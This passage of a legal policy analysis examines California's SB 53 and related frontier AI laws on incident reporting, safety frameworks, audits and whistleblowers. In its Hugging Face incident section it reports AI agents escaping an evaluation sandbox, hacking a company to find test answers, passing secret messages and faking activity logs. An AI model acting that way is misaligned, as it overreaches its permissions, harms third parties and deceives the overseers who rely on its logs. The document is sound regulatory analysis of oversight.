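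The public receives less than the AI Office does, because a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. California's act gives outside researchers a firmer right to read a developer's framework, but it does not give the state a fuller version to compare with the public one. The European approach relies more on the AI Office having enough expert staff to read what it receives.

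The code also has a broader range of reportable incidents, with separate deadlines for the first report:

| Type of serious incident | Deadline under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

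The developer must then send updates until it has resolved the incident, and a final report afterward. Some of this information could reach the United States because, as Arnold and Llerena note, the AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two independent companies train identical models in California with 2 × 10^26 operations each and release them to the public. One had $400 million in revenue in the previous calendar year and the other $600 million. Both are frontier developers, but only the second is a large frontier developer.

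Both companies must:

- publish a transparency report with the seven basic items;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours where the faster deadline applies;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- tell employees who work on these risks about their whistleblower rights.

The company with $600 million must also:

- publish a framework on the ten subjects, follow it and review it every year;
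- publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days;
- add summaries of its risk assessments and their results to the transparency report;
- send Cal OES summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework;
- run an anonymous internal channel for employees' safety concerns.

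If the smaller company had evidence that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would not have to publish that evidence, but it could not mislead the public about the danger. The larger company, with the same model, would have to summarize the results of any assessment it made under its framework. If the smaller company's revenue rose to $600 million in 2027, it would take on the additional duties in January 2028.

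The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes SB 53 as a law for developers with more than $500 million in revenue and leaves out the duties it places on smaller developers.

### The Hugging Face incident

The first major test of the incident rules came in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during an internal evaluation of hacking ability and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, to look for the evaluation's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that the company said it had never intended to release.

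All three states define a critical safety incident with the same four categories, but only California's law was in force at the time.

**Access to model weights.** The first category covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody reported an injury from the Hugging Face attack, so it falls outside this category. Even if a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under this category unless someone was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a broader version that includes property damage or loss, but that version does not govern incident reports.

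**Catastrophic harm.** The second category covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The agents' behavior resembled an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, which are both listed kinds of incident. But the harm fell far short of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The third category, loss of control, also requires death or bodily injury. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but the incident doesn't qualify because it caused neither. Arnold and Llerena recommend that states make the most serious events, such as model theft and loss of control, reportable even when they cause no harm.

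**Deception of the developer.** The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require injury or large-scale damage, and it is much harder to apply. It covers cases where a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

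In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the deception requirement was clearly met, because the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their task and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence makes deception more likely. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a METR investigation found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Falsifying a log that a developer could use to monitor a model fits the statutory wording closely.

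The evaluation exception probably doesn't cover OpenAI's test. The act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself, though KQED reports that it expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and nothing suggests it was testing whether they would deceive the company. Arnold and Llerena also think the incident arguably falls outside the exception.

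They consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's capabilities increase risk somewhat, and an attack with limited financial damage is far less severe than mass injury. But the agents had just carried out, on a small scale, two of the kinds of conduct that the act associates with catastrophe. The act doesn't specify a baseline for judging whether risk has increased.

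OpenAI therefore had a defensible argument that it did not have to report the incident, though the evidence of faked logs weakened that argument. State officials accepted that no report was due. In CalMatters' transcript of an August 10 hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold", but he did not go through the four categories. He faced questions about deaths, injuries and billion-dollar damage rather than deception, and the hearing's background paper had left out the deception category. Mission Local dates the METR report to late August, after he testified.

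It is less clear whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. Snow said that California had learned of the recent incidents through voluntary public disclosure. When a legislator asked whether the portal had received any reports, Snow said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but gave no number. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but that doesn't establish that it filed a report under SB 53. The records exemption prevents outsiders from settling the question with a public records request.

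If OpenAI did have to report, the 15 days would have ended by August 5, counting from its public announcement. The deadline is less clear if the incident became reportable only with the later discovery of the faked logs. California's deadline runs from discovery of the "critical safety incident", but the law does not specify whether that means discovering the event or discovering the facts that place it in a reportable category. New York's reasonable-belief standard would handle this case better. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches would fit this kind of attack more easily still, because it requires neither injury nor proof of deception.

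California might also have learned little from a mandatory report. The form has no questions about how difficult it was to escape the test environment, how quickly the company noticed, or whether it had seen earlier warning signs. Those are among the questions Arnold and Llerena say the public needs answered. OpenAI's voluntary account was more detailed than the form requires. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said the companies' own disclosures were probably more helpful than what the state would receive under SB 53.

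But voluntary disclosure has limits. After the OpenAI announcement, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs and disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told legislators that one model involved was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would not have required a report no matter what it did. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar escape and that none of these incidents triggered the law. Other cases may take longer to emerge. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website.

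## The duty to follow a self-written safety framework

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its frontier AI framework. Because the developer must follow the framework as well as publish it, California can fine a company that publishes a careful plan and then ignores it.

### How a promise becomes binding

Before 2026, a safety framework was a voluntary promise. A company that broke it risked criticism and, if it had misled customers, perhaps a claim under consumer protection law. A company that breaks its framework now violates a statute. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that SB 53 lets a company choose its own standards and methods but requires it to follow them.

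Suppose a company promises in its safety framework that two outside teams will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, then releases a model after only one team has finished. SB 53 doesn't require outside testing, but the company has broken the law by not following its own framework, and it could be fined up to $1 million. A rival whose framework doesn't promise outside testing could release an identical model without any and not violate SB 53.

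A developer can also bind itself to do things the law doesn't otherwise require. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, ranks dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Fortune (2026) that the policy requires OpenAI to put safeguards in place for Critical cybersecurity capabilities before it can continue development. SB 53 doesn't require developers to stop developing a model, but a developer that puts such a rule in its SB 53 framework must follow it for as long as the rule remains there.

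### False and misleading statements

SB 53 also bars frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the documents the act requires, so it appears to cover blog posts and interviews too.

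The ban on false statements and the compliance clause cover different conduct. If a company skips a promised test and admits it, it violates only the compliance clause. If it reports that it ran the test, it violates the ban as well. A company could follow its framework fully and still violate the ban, for example by announcing that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon when its own tests found that it can.

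The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exception among the late changes that answered opponents' concerns. The exception is sensible because tests of AI models are unreliable, and a developer that risked a fine for every honest mistake might say less about danger. But a developer that sincerely believed its model was safe, despite contrary results from its own tests, would probably fail the requirement of reasonableness.

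The exception covers only statements, and the compliance clause has no equivalent. A company that sincerely misreads its own framework might therefore have a defense against a charge of misleading the public but not against a charge of failing to follow it.

### What the law leaves to the developer

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum safety standard or an acceptable level of risk, require any particular test, or forbid any release. Legislators wrote in the act's findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but the act imposes no duty of care. The Assembly committee's analysis describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a developer could lawfully answer that it does nothing on some of the framework's ten subjects.

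For example, a company could write in its framework that its chief executive reads the risk assessments and then decides whether to release a model. If the assessments showed a serious danger and the chief executive released the model anyway, the company would have followed its framework.

Developers can also organize their policies around their own scale of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so an attack that killed 300 people could meet the state's definition but fall well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many lesser harms, and an SB 53 framework has to address catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. Even so, a company that designs its thresholds around thousands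 of deaths may not notice a model that could contribute to hundreds of deaths.

Finally, the developer can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes and justifies the change within the 30-day limit. The act sets no test for a good justification, so a developer could apparently justify dropping a safeguard by saying that its competitors have dropped it. A rewrite shouldn't excuse an earlier breach, but the delay before publication may make it hard for outsiders to tell which version applied on the day of a release.

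### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over the compliance clause began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The accompanying safety report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), described it as the first launch the company was treating as High in cybersecurity. A High rating means that a model may be able to facilitate significant cyber harm, especially if people automate its use or run it at scale. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and applied the rating as a precaution.

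The rating mattered because it triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch's critique of the 2025 version, notes that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered them.

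The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards required by its own safety framework. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that its framework had not required the safeguards. It read the framework as requiring them only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. The company had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on proxy tests for autonomy and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

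OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

Its critics disputed each part of this defense:

- **The wording.** Calvin wrote that, from the relevant documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Encode was one of SB 53's three sponsors, so it has an interest in showing that the law has force.
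- **The model's autonomy.** The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.
- **The timing.** The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

The benchmark evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model can lead every rival at autonomous work and still fall short of whatever level OpenAI meant in its framework. The argument about timing is harder to answer. SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to add the words "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to the framework, publish the new text with a justification, and release the model the same day.

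OpenAI instead put the narrower reading in a system card, a report about one model. If that reading changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework within 30 days, and a system card probably doesn't count as one. If it didn't, the case depends on the original wording, which OpenAI has called ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

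The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public finding on the release had emerged by early December 2026. In the fall, the California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state was formally investigating the Hugging Face incident and continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with California law. The announcement's summary of that work did not mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

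California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is the kind of failure that SB 53's compliance clause addresses, but its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty under the unfair competition law as $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

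One possible reason for that choice is that unfair competition law also prohibits fraudulent business practices. This lets the state compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did, without first establishing what a disputed sentence in a framework required. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

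### Proving a violation

To win a case over GPT-5.3-Codex under the compliance clause, the state would have to establish what the framework required, whether the model met the conditions, and whether the safeguards were missing. OpenAI wrote the text, chose the tests for autonomy and holds the records. Small differences in wording can change the state's task a great deal, as these invented examples illustrate:

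| Wording in the framework | What the state would have to prove |
|---|---|
| "We will apply these safeguards before releasing any model rated High." | The company rated the model High and released it without the safeguards |
| "We will apply these safeguards to any model rated High that also has long-range autonomy." | All of the above, and that the model had long-range autonomy |
| "We will apply the safeguards we consider appropriate." | The company never considered which safeguards were appropriate, or left out ones it had considered appropriate |

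The second promise is the one OpenAI says it made. It would be hard to enforce even if everyone agreed on the wording, because nobody has a definitive test for long-range autonomy. A court would have to decide whether the company's proxy tests were good enough, and SB 53 sets no standard for judging them.

The records can also be hard to get. In its complaint over the Hugging Face attack, the state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

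Even the first promise in the table depends on how the company rates its own model. After the July attack, Calvin and Johnston both told Fortune that, on a plain reading of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's technology appeared to have reached the Critical level. OpenAI first gave a model that rating on September 1, when *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. A company that expects legal trouble from a high rating has a reason to wait for firm proof before giving one. OpenAI's caution with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated High without such proof, exposed it to the allegation.

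### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second allegation, much of which outsiders can check by comparing documents. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet its legal duties. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each danger, the company would assign the model a risk tier from one to three, and each tier had its own safeguards.

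OpenAI published no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project alleges that the company broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The company had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control, as the Midas Project points out.

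OpenAI can argue, with some evidence, that it studied the danger of loss of control under other headings. The contents list of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes long chapters on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model, with sections on obeying restrictions, evading monitors and unintended communication between agents. All of these bear on loss of control.

That argument doesn't account for the tiers. If OpenAI never assigned them, it appears to have broken the compliance clause. If it assigned them privately, it has a different problem, because a large developer's transparency report must summarize the results of the assessments it made under its framework. Readers who don't know a model's tier also can't tell which safeguards OpenAI promised for it. This makes the September allegation stronger than the February one, though the state has not publicly ruled on either.

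### Whether binding promises reward vague ones

A company's lawyers could conclude from these disputes that vague promises are safer. A company can make a voluntary promise ambitious and precise at little legal risk. Once the promise is legally enforceable, each precise sentence creates an obligation the company could breach, while a sentence such as "we will take appropriate measures" is almost impossible to breach. SB 53 might therefore lead developers to promise less or to write vaguer promises, and the public could end up with weaker frameworks than it had before the law.

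Some of the vagueness predates the law. AI Lab Watch complained in 2025 that OpenAI's framework did not specify how certain the company had to be that its safeguards worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment". Public promises also carried some legal risk before SB 53, as California's use of its older unfair competition law shows.

SB 53 limits the problem by requiring developers to address all ten subjects, so they can't simply delete the difficult ones. New York's law will require more detail on each. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could also apply to a framework that gives a false impression of rigor, but vague language is rarely provably false.

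The right to amend the framework is a better reply, because a company that can drop a precise promise by publishing a new version has less need to make it vague. But this also means the promise binds the company only until it decides to change it. The small fines also give a company little reason to weaken its framework or to obey it, since the maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

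In 2026, three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI published a framework with numbered tiers, although the objection would predict vaguer commitments. European law may explain this better than California's does, since the framework's four dangers match those that the EU's Code of Practice tells its signatories to assess. The Future of Life Institute's finding that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks also counts against the objection. Longer documents can still contain weaker promises, though, and OpenAI's failure to publish its tiers shows how a precise commitment can create trouble for the company that makes it.

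In August OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI has tightened its practice despite this large overhead, whatever the framework's final wording.

The following month OpenAI dropped the planned release of another Astra model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Supporters of self-written rules hope for this kind of decision, but it is weak evidence that the compliance clause works, because OpenAI was also under state investigation and its agents had just attacked another company. SB 53 would not have stopped OpenAI from lowering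 the bar and releasing the model, as long as it published its reasons within 30 days.

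## How outsiders can check what developers disclose

A developer might disclose that its model gave testers no useful help with a biological weapon. To verify that claim, outsiders have to check it against evidence the developer didn't select, such as the full test records, the model itself, or the account of an employee who saw the work.

A published claim may be complete, incomplete or false. Suppose three companies each report that their model passed a test for dangerous biological knowledge. One company ran a single test and reported the result. Another ran two tests and left out the one its model failed. The third ran no test. Readers can't tell the three companies apart without access to more than the published claims.

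Outsiders can check some disclosures on their own. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's documents and found that risk tiers were missing, and researchers can test released models. But comparing documents exposes contradictions more easily than omissions, and outsiders can't test a model that only a developer's staff use.

California's law, SB 53, gives outsiders little ability to check what developers disclose. Ziosi and co-authors say it empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but the law firm Akerman finds that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework.

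### The Illinois audit

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a broader shift toward independent verification.

Under the Illinois act, an auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. The act does not create a license for auditors. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the results. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that already sells testing services to a developer could also audit it.

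The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but could also make it harder for the auditor to support a critical finding later.

The auditor mainly judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act. That section requires developers to follow a framework, publish transparency reports and summarize the risks of internal use, and it bans misleading statements. An auditor could therefore report that a company had left a failed test out of its published summary. The required audit doesn't cover the duty to report incidents or the whistleblower protections, which are in other sections, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the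 act's obligations in general.

The auditor's report must also describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must explain the auditor's methods, list the people involved, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds as for its other documents, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive only the redacted copy. However, the developer must describe and justify its redactions and keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and five years afterward.

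The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028. A developer that doesn't get an audit can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. A critical report doesn't itself lead to a penalty, but it could give the attorney general evidence that the developer didn't follow its own framework.

The biggest limit of an audit is that the auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, not whether the promises were good enough. A company whose framework lets its chief executive release any model after reading the risk assessments could release a dangerous model and still pass its audit.

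### The lack of auditors and standards

Trade groups opposed to the bill objected that nobody yet knows how to do the audit Illinois was requiring. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI safety has no settled standards and no body that certifies auditors. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, said that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". According to Akerman, the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned of "process for process's sake". The association wanted Illinois to copy Virginia and Connecticut, which told state agencies to study whether independent verification was feasible before requiring it.

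*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the objection weak for two reasons. First, companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the legal requirement should create demand for auditors and standards. Second, the audit only compares a company's conduct with its own framework and doesn't require anyone to measure how dangerous a model is. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, pointed to "a developing robust ecosystem" of auditors that includes large accounting firms.

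An accounting firm can check some of a developer's promises without a theory of AI risk. It can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, who approved the release, and whether the safeguards were in place when the model was released.

The objection is stronger for promises that require technical judgment. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have established which safeguards OpenAI had applied. But the auditor would still have had to interpret the disputed sentence and judge the proxy tests, and two competent auditors could have reached opposite conclusions.

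Even a good auditor has trouble checking vague promises. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives the example of a framework that says a company "may" seek outside expert input. The company complies whether or not it asks anyone. The center wants developers to write more concrete frameworks and suggests that the Illinois emergency agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

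Other places besides Illinois will face these problems. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

### Whether New York requires an audit

CSIS correctly reports that legislators cut the audit requirement from New York's law, although a Politico report says that the law still has one.

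S8828, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, replaces the whole article that the original act added to state law (New York State Senate, 2026). The new article requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, and to summarize how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each model. Neither clause requires developers to hire an auditor. The article has no section on audits, and Cooley confirms that the amended law dropped the audit requirement.

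The confusion probably arose because the law was signed before its agreed amendments were made. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the version Hochul signed in December 2025 still required an annual independent audit, and that nobody had said publicly whether the amendments would keep it. An accurate description of the law published that winter could therefore have been out of date by the end of March.

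### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a skipped test or a misleading summary long before an auditor does. SB 53 therefore protects some employees who report what they know, but it doesn't cover many of the people who might find a problem.

The protection applies to a "covered employee", meaning an employee whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such a person for reporting, or use a contract to prevent a report, if the person has reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

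- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
- the developer has violated SB 53.

The employee must make the report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, other companies or private research groups. Large developers must also send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses their anonymous internal channel.

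Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The criticism of the eligibility definition is fair. An engineer who maintains the computers used for training could discover that someone had copied a model's weights, but may not be eligible because managing safety incidents isn't part of the job. Contractors also appear to be ineligible, because the definition refers only to employees.

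California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects employees SB 53 does not cover, and SB 53 expressly preserves it. The statute applies when someone reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a supervisor. Reporting a danger is usually not enough unless the person also suspects a violation.

| Employee in California | Reports that the company broke SB 53 | Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
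|---|---|---|
| Works on the risk of critical safety incidents | SB 53 and the general statute apply | SB 53 applies |
| Has any other job | The general statute applies | Probably no protection from either |

The gap in the last cell matters because SB 53 leaves so much dangerous conduct lawful. Any employee who reports that a developer broke a promise in its framework can rely on the general statute. A more precise framework therefore narrows the gap, because it gives employees more violations to report and so protects more of them.

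Illinois uses the same narrow definition but also protects people outside it. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, legislators amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation against people who report violations of the new AI law in good faith. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York legislators removed the whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before it passed.

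### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details of what they had done.

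The researchers disputed this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) gives a similar account of the two positions.

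The two accounts are partly compatible, since the researchers may have shared information in good faith as part of their work and OpenAI may still have considered it a breach of policy. Outsiders would need to see the policies and the messages to judge, and neither side has published them.

Chan mentions no claim under SB 53, and it is unclear whether any of the three has brought one since. As safety researchers they could well count as covered employees, but a claim based on what they told METR would be difficult because METR, a private nonprofit, isn't among the recipients the law lists. They would have a better case if they had raised the same concerns with their managers and could show that OpenAI fired them for it. Such a retaliation suit is also one of the few ways a private person can bring SB 53 before a court.

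Outside evaluators learn much about a developer from its staff, but SB 53 doesn't protect employees for speaking to them. The researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, evaluators at OpenAI may now learn less from staff, however many documents they can read.

### Voluntary access

Some developers have recently given outsiders far more access than any state law requires. Such access can add a lot to outside checks. For example, METR uncovered the faked activity logs when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

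On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the resident examiners who work inside large banks, though bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't decide to stop admitting them. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

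OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organizations that evaluate or study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay could matter a great deal if the findings concern a model customers already use. The agreed scope also means that an assessor who finds a problem in one part of the company may have no right to look for it in another.

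The federal government has arranged a third kind of voluntary check. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have a common standard to apply. Hiring an auditor doesn't entitle the public to read the findings, and none of the deadlines is for publishing them.

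These arrangements could produce better evidence than the Illinois audit. METR's staff at Anthropic can watch decisions as the company makes them, whereas an annual auditor mostly reconstructs them afterward. But because access is voluntary, the developers that most need checking are the least likely to grant it, and those that do can narrow or end it. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to publish embarrassing findings.

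### AB 1 and state-assigned evaluators

California's AB 1 would make this kind of access compulsory. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argues that the public still learns about dangerous incidents mainly because companies choose to report them. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. A developer could not pick a lenient evaluator, as it might under the Illinois law, or dismiss a critical one.

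The bill would change several other rules that limit what outsiders can learn:

| Subject | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers count as large | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Risk assessment | The developer decides in its framework when to assess a model | Required before internal use and before release |
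| Reportable incidents | Mostly limited to those that cause injury or large-scale damage | Would include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours, or one hour if life is in imminent danger |

Requiring developers to assess their internal models would close SB 53's loophole for those that never do. A spending test would bring back the approach of New York's original RAISE Act. Cal OES could also order a developer to disclose information about an incident, and whistleblowers would have stronger protection.

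AB 1 would do more to secure evaluators' independence than their expertise. The state would have to find evaluators who understand frontier models, and developers compete for the same people. It would also have to protect what the evaluators learn. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google and Amazon, complained that even the Illinois audit would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". Evaluators who work inside a company all year would probably see more than an annual auditor does.

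The bill has unusually strong backing for one so new. Mowshowitz reports that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, that Attorney General Rob Bonta and the state's Department of Justice are co-sponsors, and that individual researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed it. Congress could still block the bill. Newsweek reports that the draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years and could conflict with some of California's proposed testing requirements.

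## State enforcement and the obstacles to private lawsuits

An outsider who discovers that a developer has broken SB 53 can publicize the violation or report it to the state, but only California's attorney general can sue for the fine (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Private plaintiffs have to rely mostly on older laws, which require them to prove things that a breach of a disclosure duty rarely involves, such as lost money or physical injury.

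### The size of the penalties

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on the violation's severity. A large frontier developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. Some summaries wrongly give the maximum as $10 million, a figure that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes to an earlier draft of the law.

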